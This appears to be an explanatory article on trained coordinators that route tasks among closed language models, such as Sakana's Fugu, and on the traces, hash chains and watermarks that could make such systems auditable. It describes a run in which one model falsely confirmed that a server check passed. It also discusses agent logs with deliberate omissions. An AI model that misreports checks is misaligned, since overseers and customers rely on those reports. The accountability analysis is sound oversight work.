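# Trained routers over black-box models: oversight, error attribution and accountability

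## How a trained coordinator divides work among models it cannot inspect

The companies that build the strongest large language models mostly keep them on their own computers and let outside software send requests through a programming interface (an API). Usually, the customer names a model in the request and that model, run by one company, writes the answer, so if the answer is wrong, there is one model to examine and one company to ask.

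Some services now place a trained model, the coordinator, between the customer and the models that do the work. The customer sends a request to a single address, and the coordinator decides which of these worker models will handle it and how. The worker models available to the coordinator at a given time are its pool. A coordinator that picks only one model at a time is usually called a router. The company that trains the coordinator and sells the combined service is the operator, and the companies behind the workers are the model providers. In June 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI began selling such a service, called Fugu. Sakana AI wrote in its launch post, *Sakana Fugu* (2026), "From the outside, you simply call one model."

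Most workers in such a service are black-box models. The coordinator and its operator can send them inputs and read their outputs, but the weights and internal activity stay with the provider. Model merging, an older way of combining models, averages or splices their weights and so needs access to them. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) presents coordination as the alternative for closed models, since it needs only the workers' answers.

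A developer can divide work among several models in ordinary code, without a trained coordinator. One model might draft, a second check and a third merge. Anyone who wants to know why a certain model took part can read the code. But a fixed arrangement suits some requests badly. In Mixture-of-Agents, a hand-designed scheme, several models answer and one more combines their answers. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this scheme, with a pool of seven models, solved 38.6 percent of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. GPT-5, one of the seven, solved 57.5 percent alone. In the logs, wrong solutions from weaker models often misled the model that wrote the final answer. The paper's trained coordinator, the Conductor, solved 64.3 percent with the same pool.

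A trained coordinator replaces the developer's written rule with one learned from tasks with checkable answers and stored in the model's weights. The division of labour can now change with every request, and nobody can look up the rule that determines it. Training also seems to make the coordinator better than a general-purpose model at judging what each worker does well. When Nielsen and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as coordinators without such training, the two averaged 70.0 and 71.6 over four benchmarks, against 75.6 for the trained Conductor. Both divided the work using prior assumptions about which model was good at what, and these did not match the results.

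Other groups besides Sakana AI have built systems that divide work among models. RouterDC, which Shuhao Chen and colleagues published in 2024, learns to send each request to the one model that suits it best. MasRouter, by Yanwei Yue and colleagues (2025), learns to choose models, roles and a pattern of collaboration from options that people designed. OpenRouter offers a commercial system, Fusion (2026), in which several models deliberate and, by Sakana AI's account, a fixed model always writes the synthesis. Fugu is a useful case because Sakana AI has published its method in some detail, although *Fugu blends models task by task*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists its orchestration recipes, datasets, architectures and parameter counts as undisclosed.

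### Trinity: a model and a role at each turn

Fugu grew out of two research systems. The first, Trinity, has a coordinator far smaller than most of its workers. In *Trinity*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) started with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and trained fewer than 20,000 parameters, some already in the model and some added to it. The seven workers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and four open models, two of which were the same model with and without extended reasoning.

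A run has up to five turns in the main experiments. At each turn, the coordinator processes the customer's question and everything the run has produced so far into a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text. A small added layer, the head, converts the hidden state into ten scores, one for each of the seven workers and three roles. A higher score makes that worker or role more likely to be chosen. The coordinator also generates text, as any language model does, but the system discards it.

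The three roles are Thinker, Worker and Verifier. A Thinker plans, breaks the problem down or criticises a partial solution. A Worker (a narrower term here than "worker model") carries out a concrete piece of the task, such as doing a calculation or writing code. A Verifier checks the solution so far and returns a verdict of accept or revise, sometimes with a diagnosis. After the scores determine the model and role, the surrounding software adds a short prompt for that role and sends it to the chosen model with the question and the transcript. The software then lightly processes the reply and appends the result to the transcript, so later models can read something different from what the chosen model wrote.

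In the published example, the coordinator handled a depreciation problem by calling a Thinker to break down the task, then a Worker to do the calculations, and then a Verifier, which confirmed the answer and pointed out edge cases. The run stops when a Verifier accepts an answer. If none has accepted by the last turn, the customer receives the latest output, and the stopping rule does not add a warning.

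The coordinator's choice of model and its choice of role both affect the result. In ablations, which remove one component at a time, the full *Trinity* system averaged 70.4 over four benchmarks. The average fell to 67.0 without the roles and to 66.0 with GPT-5 doing every job. A run may therefore fail because the coordinator chose the wrong model, because it gave the right model the wrong role, or because a well-chosen model made a mistake.

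### Fugu: a score for each worker

The standard version of Fugu, which Sakana AI built for speed, uses Trinity's head without the roles. When the coordinator starts processing a request, the head computes one score per worker from a hidden state at an early position. The system then passes the request to the selected worker, whose reply becomes the answer. Selection adds little delay because the coordinator generates no text.

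Each request goes to one worker, but a longer task can pass through several because the coordinator chooses again each time the conversation continues. Sakana AI describes an example from Terminal Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer. The task involved merging two versions of a program. GPT-5.5 set up the work, fetched both versions and began the merge. When the computer reported a conflict between them, Fugu switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which rechecked the setup, resolved the merge and found that neither version contained the rule that the task required. Opus then worked out the rule from scratch.

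Sakana AI attributes the switch at that point to Opus's skill at debugging, which is plausible but is an interpretation made after the fact. The coordinator produced only a row of scores, with no explanation. An operator that stores the scores can tell whether the decision was close, but not which feature of the request decided it. In the Trinity experiments, a linear classifier could tell from the hidden state, without error, which of four benchmarks a question came from, so the coordinator evidently has information about the type of task when it chooses a model. This helps explain its pattern of choices across many requests, but is much less useful for explaining a single surprising choice.

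### Conductor and Fugu-Ultra: a written workflow

The second research system, the Conductor, works by writing. It is a language model with 7 billion parameters, and its prompt contains the customer's question and a numbered list of workers. Nielsen and colleagues withheld the workers' names so that a model's reputation could not bias the coordinator. After some reasoning in text, the Conductor writes out a workflow in the form of three lists of equal length:

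- the number of the worker assigned to each step;
- the subtask for each step, in plain language;
- the access list for each step, which determines how much of the earlier work that worker will see.

In one published example, the task was to write a program that counts certain stretches of a list of numbers. The Conductor assigned model 2 to develop an efficient algorithm and gave it an empty access list. It assigned model 0 to implement that algorithm in Python and gave it access to everything that came before.

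Software then runs the steps in order. Each worker receives its subtask, preceded by any earlier subtasks and replies its access list allows, formatted like past messages in a conversation. The last worker's reply is the final answer. A workflow may have up to five steps, and the Conductor used three on average. It tended to write one or two steps for factual multiple-choice questions and three or four for hard programming problems. In one variant, the Conductor can call itself. It reads the result of its first workflow and either keeps it or writes another workflow.

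Access lists determine the shape of a workflow. If every worker sees all earlier work, the workflow is a chain. If two workers start with empty lists and a third sees both their outputs, it is a small tree in which the first two attempts are independent. Sakana AI reports a tree of this kind for a question about the computer game *Heroes of Might and Magic III*. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each attempted the question alone. Gemini inferred a wrong defence statistic, and GPT-5.5 misapplied a rule. A second instance of Gemini read both attempts, identified the sound parts of each and combined them into a correct answer, which would be hard to attribute to any one model.

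Fugu-Ultra, the slower and stronger product, is a scaled-up Conductor. Like the original, it writes workflows of up to five steps. At launch, its pool included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

For oversight, the most important difference between the two products is that Fugu gives no written reason for its choice of worker, while Fugu-Ultra produces a plan that a person can read. The plan lists which workers are used, what instruction each one gets and what each one can see. The software executes these three lists exactly as written, so they are a dependable record of what the coordinator ordered. The reasoning that comes before the lists is less dependable, because nothing forces the lists to follow from it. A reader could establish from the plan that a certain worker was told to look for faults, but could only infer whether the coordinator had good grounds for choosing that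 worker.

The customer does not see the scores or the plan. Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, describes this routing information as proprietary.

### What the workers see of each other's work

Workers in Fugu-Ultra can issue function calls, which are requests to run a command, open a file or query a service in the customer's environment, and then continue with the result. When a single model does this, the conversation transcript is the only record the system needs, because every result goes back to the same model. With several workers, the system must also track which worker issued each call and that worker's place in the workflow, or it would return results to the wrong one. Sakana AI calls this information the workflow state, which comprises the selected models, their subtasks and the permitted flows of information. The operator's software therefore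 holds much of what an investigator would later want to know, at least while the interaction lasts.

Fugu-Ultra isolates the workers within a workflow from one another. Each worker can access its own calls and their results, but can access other workers' activity only as far as its access list allows. According to Sakana AI, without this rule all the other workers follow the path of the first one to interact with the environment, and they add little. The company calls this orchestration collapse.

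In one run on SWE Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software repairs, a second model helped by taking a fresh look at the problem. The task was to fix an error that appeared when a user of a login system added a second device. Opus traced the error through the server and deep into a library, then got stuck. GPT-5.5 started from scratch and found that the fault was on the user's side, where two processes were interfering with each other. Opus used that finding to change its approach and write the fix.

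Workers can, however, see the function calls from earlier workflows in the same conversation. Each new message from the customer starts a new workflow, and without this access each worker would have to rediscover the same files and facts.

These two rules affect how far a mistake can spread. Within a workflow, a worker's false statement reaches only the workers whose access lists include it. In the next workflow, all workers receive the earlier function calls as background. Isolation also covers only what workers read, not the machine they act on. If one worker leaves behind a file or a running program, the next may find it regardless of the access lists.

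### The package-server run

A leftover program of this sort caused the trouble in one of Sakana AI's published runs. For a task from Terminal Bench 2.1, Fugu-Ultra had to set up a server from which other computers could install a Python package called vectorops, much as they would from PyPI, the public index of Python software.

Fugu-Ultra first assigned GPT-5.5 to build the server and then confirm that it was reachable. GPT-5.5 built it and confirmed with a check that it responded.

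Fugu-Ultra then assigned Claude Opus 4.8 to list every concrete risk in what GPT-5.5 had built. Opus found three faults:

- GPT-5.5 had used Python's plain file server instead of pypiserver, a program made for hosting packages.
- It had assembled the package file by hand with a general compression tool, which made the file fragile.
- It had not properly handled the stripped-down version of the Debian operating system on the machine, so that several commands would fail.

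While following these up, Opus found a worse problem, which was that the reachability check had been wrong. The response GPT-5.5 took as confirmation had come from an orphaned server process, one that was still running with nothing managing it.

The findings went back to GPT-5.5, which used them to complete the build successfully.

GPT-5.5 built a faulty server and also reported that it worked. The second error is more troublesome for oversight, because a later worker, or a person reading the record, would normally rely on a statement that a check has passed. If the workflow had ended after the first step, the customer would have received a defective server with an assurance that it worked. The coordinator prevented this by ordering an inspection and assigning it to a different model.

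This case is limited evidence because Sakana AI chose it to illustrate a successful strategy and describes it in a single paragraph, without the wording of the subtasks, the access lists or the raw outputs. It shows that one worker can catch another's false confirmation, but not how often this happens or how often a false confirmation goes undetected.

### Who can see what

If a customer had ordered the same server through the commercial service, information about the run would be split among several parties. The customer would get the answer and a bill. Sakana AI reports token usage (tokens are the word fragments that models process) and cost for each request. Its console documentation describes usage fields that, for Fugu-Ultra, separate the work visible to the user from orchestration. Each provider would receive the traffic to its own model. The table shows what each party would receive,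 not what it would keep.

| Part of one Fugu-Ultra run | Customer | Operator | Each model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | Yes | Yes | Whatever part the system passes to its model |
| Workers chosen, subtasks and access lists | No | Yes | Its own model's subtask, and earlier subtasks that the access list admits |
| Workers' intermediate replies | No | Yes | Its own model's replies, and others that the access list admits |
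| Function calls and their results | Those that run in the customer's environment, without the worker's name | Yes, with the worker that issued each | Its own model's calls, and calls from earlier workflows in the conversation |
| Final answer | Yes | Yes | During the run, only if its model wrote the answer |
| Tokens and cost | Totals for the request, with orchestration listed separately | Yes | Tokens that its own model processed |
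| Weights and internal activity of the workers | No | Only for open models that it runs itself | Its own model's |

In the package-server run, OpenAI's systems would have received a request to build a server and later a list of faults to repair. Anthropic's would have received a request to find risks in someone else's work. Neither company could have reconstructed the whole run from the requests it received. The customer would have seen commands running on a machine, with no sign that two different models had issued them. Only the operator could have put the sequence together, and even the operator could not have seen the process inside GPT-5.5 that led it to accept the wrong server's response.

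Before a run begins, customers using the standard version of Fugu can remove models from the pool, for example to satisfy a rule about where data may go. Fugu-Ultra's pool is fixed, although Sakana AI offers to discuss special configurations with large customers.

### Why companies build such systems

Coordinating several models can help because no single model is best at everything. In programming experiments by Nielsen and colleagues, the most successful workflows used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to plan and GPT-5 to write the final code. GPT-5 did worse as the planner. If models' strengths differ in this way, a coordinator that has learned them can outperform every worker in its pool.

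The published scores mostly support this. Across the eleven benchmarks in the technical report, Fugu-Ultra beat the best of the three named workers on seven, tied on one and fell short on three. On SWE Bench Pro, Sakana AI reports 73.7 for Fugu-Ultra and 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8, the best worker on that test. On Terminal Bench 2.1, Fugu-Ultra scored 82.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.2. Some margins are very small. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, Fugu-Ultra scored 50.0 against 49.8. Most of the workers' scores come from their providers or from public leaderboards, where the test setup may have differed, so a gap of a point or less is weak evidence that one system is better.

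The standard version of Fugu had more mixed results. It beat all three workers on Terminal Bench 2.1, with 80.2, but scored only 59.0 on SWE Bench Pro, ten points below Opus alone. On these figures, a customer with work like the tasks in SWE Bench Pro would have done better to call Opus directly. According to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu adds Nvidia Nemotron*, early independent testers also criticised the system's speed and cost.

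An operator can also improve the service by changing the pool. Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points over the first version after the company brought in newer models. By December 2026 the range had expanded to include Fugu Max and Fugu Cyber, and Fugu-Ultra had reached version 2.0, which the product page describes as drawing on a swappable pool of open and specialised models. Changing the pool complicates oversight, because a product may run on different models in December than it did in June under the same name.

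Sakana AI also argued that a coordinator reduces dependence on a single vendor. At launch, the company pointed to the export controls that had recently cut off access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and said that an organisation or country that runs critical services on one company's API faces the same risk. If a provider withdraws, a coordinator can send the work elsewhere. This is a real benefit, and it would be greatest for a customer with no staff to test and switch models. But the protection depends on which models are in the pool. The three workers that Sakana AI named at launch all came from American companies, so a broad American restriction could have removed them together. The later move toward open models reduces that exposure.

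The customer also becomes dependent on the operator. Sakana AI does not offer Fugu in the European Union or European Economic Area while it works toward compliance with data-protection law and other EU rules.

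## Recording a run so that it can be examined later

The operator's software needs the details of a run only until it returns the answer. Anyone who wants to examine the run later depends on the record the operator chose to keep, called a trace. A full trace holds each step's inputs, outputs and settings, while an output-only trace holds only what each worker wrote.

### What a full trace holds

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a trace format for TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs from three systems built on language models. Each trace begins with the task, the system's name, its components' prompts and tools, and its design documents and code. Each step is then recorded with its number, the name of the component that acted, the component's complete input and output, and a raw log of any tool calls, including their arguments, results and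 status. Who&When, an earlier collection of failed runs, left out the inputs, which makes failure attribution much less accurate.

A trained coordinator makes further entries necessary, because its choices come from its weights:

- the version of the coordinator, since retraining can change its choice for an identical request;
- the pool at that moment, including any models the customer had excluded;
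- the score of every worker at every turn for a router such as the standard Fugu, or the complete plan for Fugu-Ultra;
- the exact version of the model that replied at each step, with its settings and access list;
- the worker that issued each tool call.

The trace needs every worker's score, including those of the workers not chosen, to show how close the choice was. In the later stage of Fugu's training, Sakana AI had the coordinator draw workers at random, with chances proportional to the exponential of their scores. Scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1 would give three workers chances of 49, 44 and 7 percent, so the first would be only slightly more likely to be chosen than the second. If a live service also draws at random, the trace also needs the result of the draw, since the same scores could have sent the request to a different worker.

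An operator should also keep the plan as the coordinator wrote it, not only the three lists that the software extracted. Plans that the software could not parse earned no reward in training, which discourages malformed plans but does not rule them out. If one occurred, a trace with only the extracted lists would contain no record of it. The operator should also save each worker's final input. An investigator could in principle reassemble it from the subtask, the access list and the earlier replies, but the software formats this material before sending it, and in Trinity it also edits the replies, so only a saved copy is certain to match what the worker read.

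### A sample record

The table below is an illustration, not a real trace. The order of the models and the faults they found come from Sakana AI's account of the package-server run. The wording, access lists, settings, commands and version labels are invented. The record would also have a heading with the run number, the coordinator's version, the pool and the full plan.

| Field | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
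|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask | Build a package server for vectorops and confirm that it is reachable | List every concrete risk in the server from step 1 | Repair the faults from step 2 |
| Model requested | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| Model that responded | GPT-5.5, version A | Claude Opus 4.8, version B | GPT-5.5, version A |
| Access list | Empty | Step 1 | Steps 1 and 2 |
| Settings | Maximum reasoning effort, no seed | Maximum reasoning effort, no seed | Maximum reasoning effort, no seed |
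| Full input | File 1-in | File 2-in | File 3-in |
| Tool calls and results | Start file server; request package page; response "200 OK" | List running processes; find an older server still answering | Stop old server; start pypiserver; install package from it |
| Full output | File 1-out: server built and reachable | File 2-out: three faults and a false reachability check | File 3-out: build complete |

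With this record, an investigator could see that GPT-5.5 based its confirmation on one response, and that Opus later traced that response to another process. Without step 2, the error would be much harder to find. The response "200 OK" shows only that some server answered, and GPT-5.5 did not check which one. A trace of model traffic contains only what the workers looked at, so the orphaned process would not appear in step 1.

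A snapshot of the machine's files and running processes after each step would fill this gap. Chen and colleagues come close by supplying a runnable copy of the system and its environment with each trace. This is harder in a commercial service, because the commands may run on the customer's machine, where only the customer can take the snapshot.

### How software collects the record

Chen and colleagues collected their traces by placing a thin layer of software between the agents and the model APIs. The layer copies every request and response, and the tool interactions that follow, without changes to the agents' code. Later processing extracts only simple labels, such as the agent's name and the type of step, and leaves the text unchanged.

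In a service like Fugu, only the operator can put this layer where it would record calls to every worker. Even there, it would miss the scores in the standard version of Fugu, because the head computes them inside the coordinator and no API call includes them. The operator has to log the scores separately.

Operators can base the format of the entries on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common conventions for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines fields for a model call, including the temperature (which controls how random the output is), the seed, the reason the model stopped, the token counts and the response's identifier. The conventions also define separate fields for the model that the caller requested and the model that responded. In an example from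 Greptime (2026), a database company, the caller requests gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 responds. An operator that logged only the requested name would not know later which version had responded.

The second field is less useful to a customer of a combined service, because it holds whatever name the operator returns. OpenTelemetry warns that the monitoring software may also record the wrong provider, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format.

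A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds fields for each agent's identifier, name and version. These fields record the coordinator's version and the worker behind each step. Neither document has a standard field for the pool, the workers' scores or the access list, so an operator would have to define its own fields, and another company's tools might not recognise them.

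OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. The project now maintains them in a separate repository, according to *Moved*, a notice on its site. TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, reports that the repository still had "Development" status and no official release on August 21, 2026. A trace should therefore record which version of the conventions it follows.

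By default, software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions doesn't record instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are large and often sensitive. An operator that uses a standard monitoring library with its default settings will therefore collect timings, token counts and model names, but none of the text. For live services, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, with a reference to it in the span.

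### Showing that nobody has altered the record

The operator keeps the only full trace, and some traces will contain evidence against the operator, so a customer or regulator may reasonably want more than the operator's word that a trace is genuine.

The easiest way to make tampering with a log detectable is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data that changes whenever the data does. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls which tools an agent may use, each log entry contains its own hash, calculated from the previous entry's hash, a sequence number and the entry's contents. If someone edits or deletes an entry, the chain no longer matches from that point on. An administrator with full access could still rewrite the entire log and recalculate every hash. To make this detectable, the operator must regularly deposit the latest hash somewhere the operator cannot alter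 it.

Audit entries take little time to write and little space to store. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes adding a chained entry each time information passes from one part of a system to another, and cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. At that size, a run with a thousand transfers would produce half a megabyte of audit records, and a million such runs a day would produce half a terabyte daily. The stored text would take additional space.

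A hash chain protects the entries in a log but cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) states this as a formal result. An unlogged action changes neither the signed entries nor their hashes, so every check still passes. The paper cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none, while a second log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

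The result means that one authentic entry can be enough to prove that a system broke a rule, but proving that it never did so takes independent records in which any violation would have appeared. For a service like Fugu, these could come from the model providers, which have their own records of the requests they received, and from the customer, which can log the commands that ran on its machines. If the operator's trace contained two calls to GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's usage records showed three, a step would be missing from the trace.

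Signed receipts bind a company to its account of a single call. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025), a wrapper around each external call hashes the arguments, forwards the request, hashes the result and signs both hashes. The signer cannot later deny the call or alter the record of it without detection. *AEX* (2026) extends receipts to requests that pass through several companies, each of which signs a statement linking its output to what it received. These statements establish who vouched for an output but, by design, not which model produced it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that a receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. The objection is right about model substitution, but a signed false statement is still useful evidence once other records contradict it.

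An intermediary can also prove which software it runs. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a gateway that forwards requests from inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose hardware certifies the code inside it. In a live test of 30 requests to GPT-5.5, the client received and accepted a signed closing record each time. Checking the certificate and setting up the encrypted session, which each happen once per session, each took under 5 milliseconds in 95 percent of cases. The live test used only one route, and requests spread over several routes were tested only in a controlled setting. An operator could use such a gateway to show that its software forwarded a request unaltered, but would still have to rely on the provider's account of what happened to the request afterward.

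The provider could close that last gap only by running the model itself in a trusted environment, which is called attested inference. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the hardware signs a hash of the model's weights to certify the exact model that ran. The system hashes the weights only once, at startup, but a separate hardware certificate for every answer would account for most of its overhead, so it groups many answers under one signature. FlashProve-Next points out that attestation shifts trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that it works only on certain graphics processors, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

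The major providers do not yet offer this to API customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock exposed it through their model APIs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document it. Since the hardware exists, the paper estimates that providers could comply with a mandate within two or three years.

A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a computation ran correctly, without requiring trust in the hardware or disclosing the weights. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient earlier system took 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a standard server takes to read the prompt. Its proofs also covered a simplified, whole-number version of the model. In long texts, that version's output can drift from the real model's, leaving an honest provider unable to produce a valid proof.

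For an operator whose workers are closed models, a hash chain with an outside deposit and signed receipts are practical now and can establish what the operator recorded at the time. The operator can't prove which model ran until the providers supply a way to do so.

### Tracing contributions through the text itself

All these methods require someone to have kept a log. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) treats a complete log of prompts and responses as the ground truth about who wrote a text. A watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds while a model is writing, and the paper treats it as a way to estimate from the text alone what the log would show.

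Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, apply the idea to several agents at once, with a method called implicit execution tracing. A language model writes by scoring every token in its vocabulary and then drawing the next token according to these scores. Each agent has a secret key. Before each draw, the software shuffles the vocabulary in an order set by the agent's key and the preceding text, slightly raises or lowers the scores in a pattern specific to that agent, and undoes the shuffle. The agent's writing then favours certain tokens, too slightly for a reader to notice.

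An auditor who holds the keys tests every token against every agent. The score of agent *a* at position *t* is an average over the next *w* tokens:

f(t, a) = (1/w) · Σ xⱼ(a), for j from t to t + w − 1

Here xⱼ(a) measures how well token *j* fits the pattern of agent *a*, and *w* was 64 in the main tests. The average stays near zero for an agent that did not write the passage and is positive for the agent that did. The auditor then looks for points where the best-scoring agent's lead changes abruptly, treats them as boundaries between authors, and assigns each passage to the agent that scores highest on it.

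The main tests used teams of four, five and six agents, arranged as a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 samples for each combination. The method assigned between 81.8 and 86.7 percent of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-v3.1, which had to judge from the text alone, stayed below 33 percent. Older watermarks adapted to the same task came much closer. For four agents in a tree, the best of these reached 84.2 percent, against 86.7 for the new method.

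The recovered names also helped with failure attribution. With the agents' original names in place, three standard attribution methods found the responsible agent in between 33 and 54 percent of failed runs. After Nian and colleagues removed the names, the methods found it in at most 4.2 percent. With names recovered from the watermark, they found it in 21.5 to 24.5 percent, so the watermark is a poor substitute for a log.

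Rewriting weakens the watermark signal. Translating the text into French and back lowered token accuracy by at most 2.4 points, while translating it into Chinese and back lowered it by over 5. Replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text lowered it by 5.6 points. In these tests, the auditor already knew where each passage began and ended, and nobody was trying to remove the signal. The watermark had no significant effect on accuracy in 200 arithmetic and school mathematics problems, though a sample of this size could miss a small effect.

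For a service like Fugu, the method faces two obstacles. The first is access to the token scores, which the software must alter at every step. This was possible in the tests because every agent was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, but callers of a closed API do not have that control. Only the provider could add the watermark, so every provider in the pool would have to cooperate and register a key with the auditor. Providers can mark their own output, as Google has reportedly done in Gemini with a watermark called SynthID-Text, but a shared scheme for tracing work across rival companies would require much more coordination.

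The second obstacle is that a customer of Fugu-Ultra receives only the last worker's reply, whereas the tests used transcripts that contained every agent's text. In the package-server run, the watermark would have identified GPT-5.5, and Opus's discovery of the false check would have left no trace unless GPT-5.5 had copied Opus's words.

Another type of watermark works through closed APIs because it marks decisions rather than wording. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model to list its possible next actions with a probability for each. Ordinary software then picks one using a secret key instead of a random draw, so that the choices follow the same probabilities but also encode an identifier. A coordinator that scores its workers already produces such a list, so an operator could mark its routing decisions this way.

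However, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is This Your Agent?* that decoding the mark relies on the probabilities recorded at the time. An operator who has kept those probabilities already has the most important part of the routing log. The alternative they propose recovers 98.5 percent of the identifier's bits without them, but it requires two small trained additions to the model, which again rules out closed workers.

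### Why a complete record does not allow an exact replay

Even a perfect log would not let an investigator repeat a run exactly. Logs are also often incomplete, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer and providers of closed models commonly return only a summary of it, or none of it. In the package-server run, the operator could have stored the response that misled GPT-5.5 and the conclusion GPT-5.5 drew from it, but probably not the full reasoning in between.

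Providers also update their models and eventually retire old versions. A precise version name helps an investigator rerun a recorded step only while the provider still serves that version. After that, the investigator can read the step but cannot run it again.

Identical calls to the same version can also produce different answers, because the model draws its tokens at random. Some APIs accept a seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random draws, but according to OpenTelemetry's definition, requests with the same seed are only "more likely to return same result". A replay is therefore closer to a new sample than to a repetition. If a run fails once and then succeeds with a different worker, the difference may be due to chance. For a meaningful comparison, the investigator has to repeat the run with each worker several times, keeping the recorded outputs of the earlier steps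 fixed.

The coordinator is easier to replay than its workers, because the operator owns its weights. If the operator has kept the old version and the exact input, it can recalculate the scores and should get almost the same numbers. The choice of worker is therefore the most reproducible part of the run, even though the customer cannot see it.

Protecting personal data also limits how long a full trace can be kept. Customers' requests may contain names, medical details or confidential code, and a full trace copies this material at every step whose access list includes it. aiAuthZ encrypts the sensitive contents and calculates its hash chain from their fingerprints, so the contents can be deleted without breaking the chain. When the retention period ends, the software erases the contents but keeps the entries. An auditor can still verify that each decision took place, but nobody can replay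 the step or find out what a worker got wrong. The retention period therefore sets a deadline for any investigation, whatever minimum the law or a contract imposes.

### The case for ordinary code

Some developers would avoid much of this difficulty by writing the coordination as ordinary code. In *Orchestral AI*, Roman and Roman (2026) present their framework, which finishes each operation before starting the next. When something fails, the developer gets a complete stack trace, the list of nested function calls that led to the failure. Roman and Roman describe such runs as deterministic and reproducible, which is true of the order in which the code runs, but the models' replies can still vary.

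The consultancy Thoughtworks makes a similar argument about Fugu. If a company routes requests in its own code, the routing decision appears in its own trace, and its engineers can log, replay, override and test it. Fugu hides this decision and adds a second unpredictable layer on top of the models.

Sakana AI could answer the part of this criticism that concerns secrecy by showing customers the routing record, but the record wouldn't explain why the router made its choices. In hand-written code, a developer might follow the call chain to a line that sends all database questions to a certain model, see why it applied and correct it. In the standard version of Fugu, the chain would end at an instruction to call the worker that the scores selected, and the reason for the scores lies in the coordinator's weights. A stack trace would explain slightly more in Fugu-Ultra, because ordinary software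 executes its plan. The trace could show that Opus inspected the server because the plan's second step required it, but no line of code determined that the plan should include an inspection.

A trained coordinator is also harder to correct than a set of written rules, which a developer can change one at a time. Retraining the coordinator to fix one bad choice may change its choices on many other requests, and the operator will need the stored inputs from earlier runs to find out which ones.

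## Finding out which models produced an answer when no record is given

The operator holds the trace, so a customer who wants to know which models produced an answer depends first on what the operator discloses. Some commercial operators routinely name the models. Microsoft's model router, sold through its Foundry platform, picks a single model for each request, and Microsoft states in its documentation that the response always includes that model's name. In an example from Microsoft, the customer's code requests "model-router" and the response names gpt-4.1-nano. Customers can also break down their traffic by underlying model in Microsoft's monitoring tool. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, describes the routing decisions as auditable after the fact, though the model's name alone doesn't explain why the router chose it.

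OpenRouter discloses more. Each response from its Auto Router names the chosen model, and customers who ask for routing metadata also get the candidates, their estimated costs and the reason for the choice. This is especially useful in long conversations, because the router may choose a different model at every turn. It chooses by using a fast model to rate eleven aspects of each request, such as task type and difficulty, then weighing the ratings against prices and benchmark results.

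Fugu's customers get no such information. Sakana AI treats it as proprietary, and its FAQ states that it "is not exposed by design."

This reason deserves some weight. *OpenFugu*, an independent project, has already rebuilt Fugu's mechanism from the published papers and released files, but competitors still lack the product's trained weights and the choices they produce. Learning to make those choices was expensive, because Sakana AI created Fugu's first training labels by running every worker several times on each question in a large collection. A competitor that could see Fugu's choice for each of a million requests could train an imitation without repeating most of that work. OpenRouter has less to lose from such copying, since it earns its money from access to the models and charges nothing extra for the Auto Router.

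The argument is weaker for Fugu-Ultra, where most of the valuable information is in the subtasks and access lists. Sakana AI could keep those secret and still tell the customer which models took part. Its technical report already gives similar information in aggregate, charting each model's share of the work on several benchmarks. GPT-5.5 does the most on Terminal Bench, and Gemini 3.1 Pro does the most on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. In the standard version of Fugu, the routing decision is only the choice of model, so naming the model would give away more. Even then, Sakana AI could show the record to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

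### The dispute over model switching in ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI faced complaints about a router that chose only among its own models. On September 2, OpenAI had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an account on a personal site, an investigation posted on X on September 27 used technical data from the service to show that ChatGPT was passing some prompts to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety.

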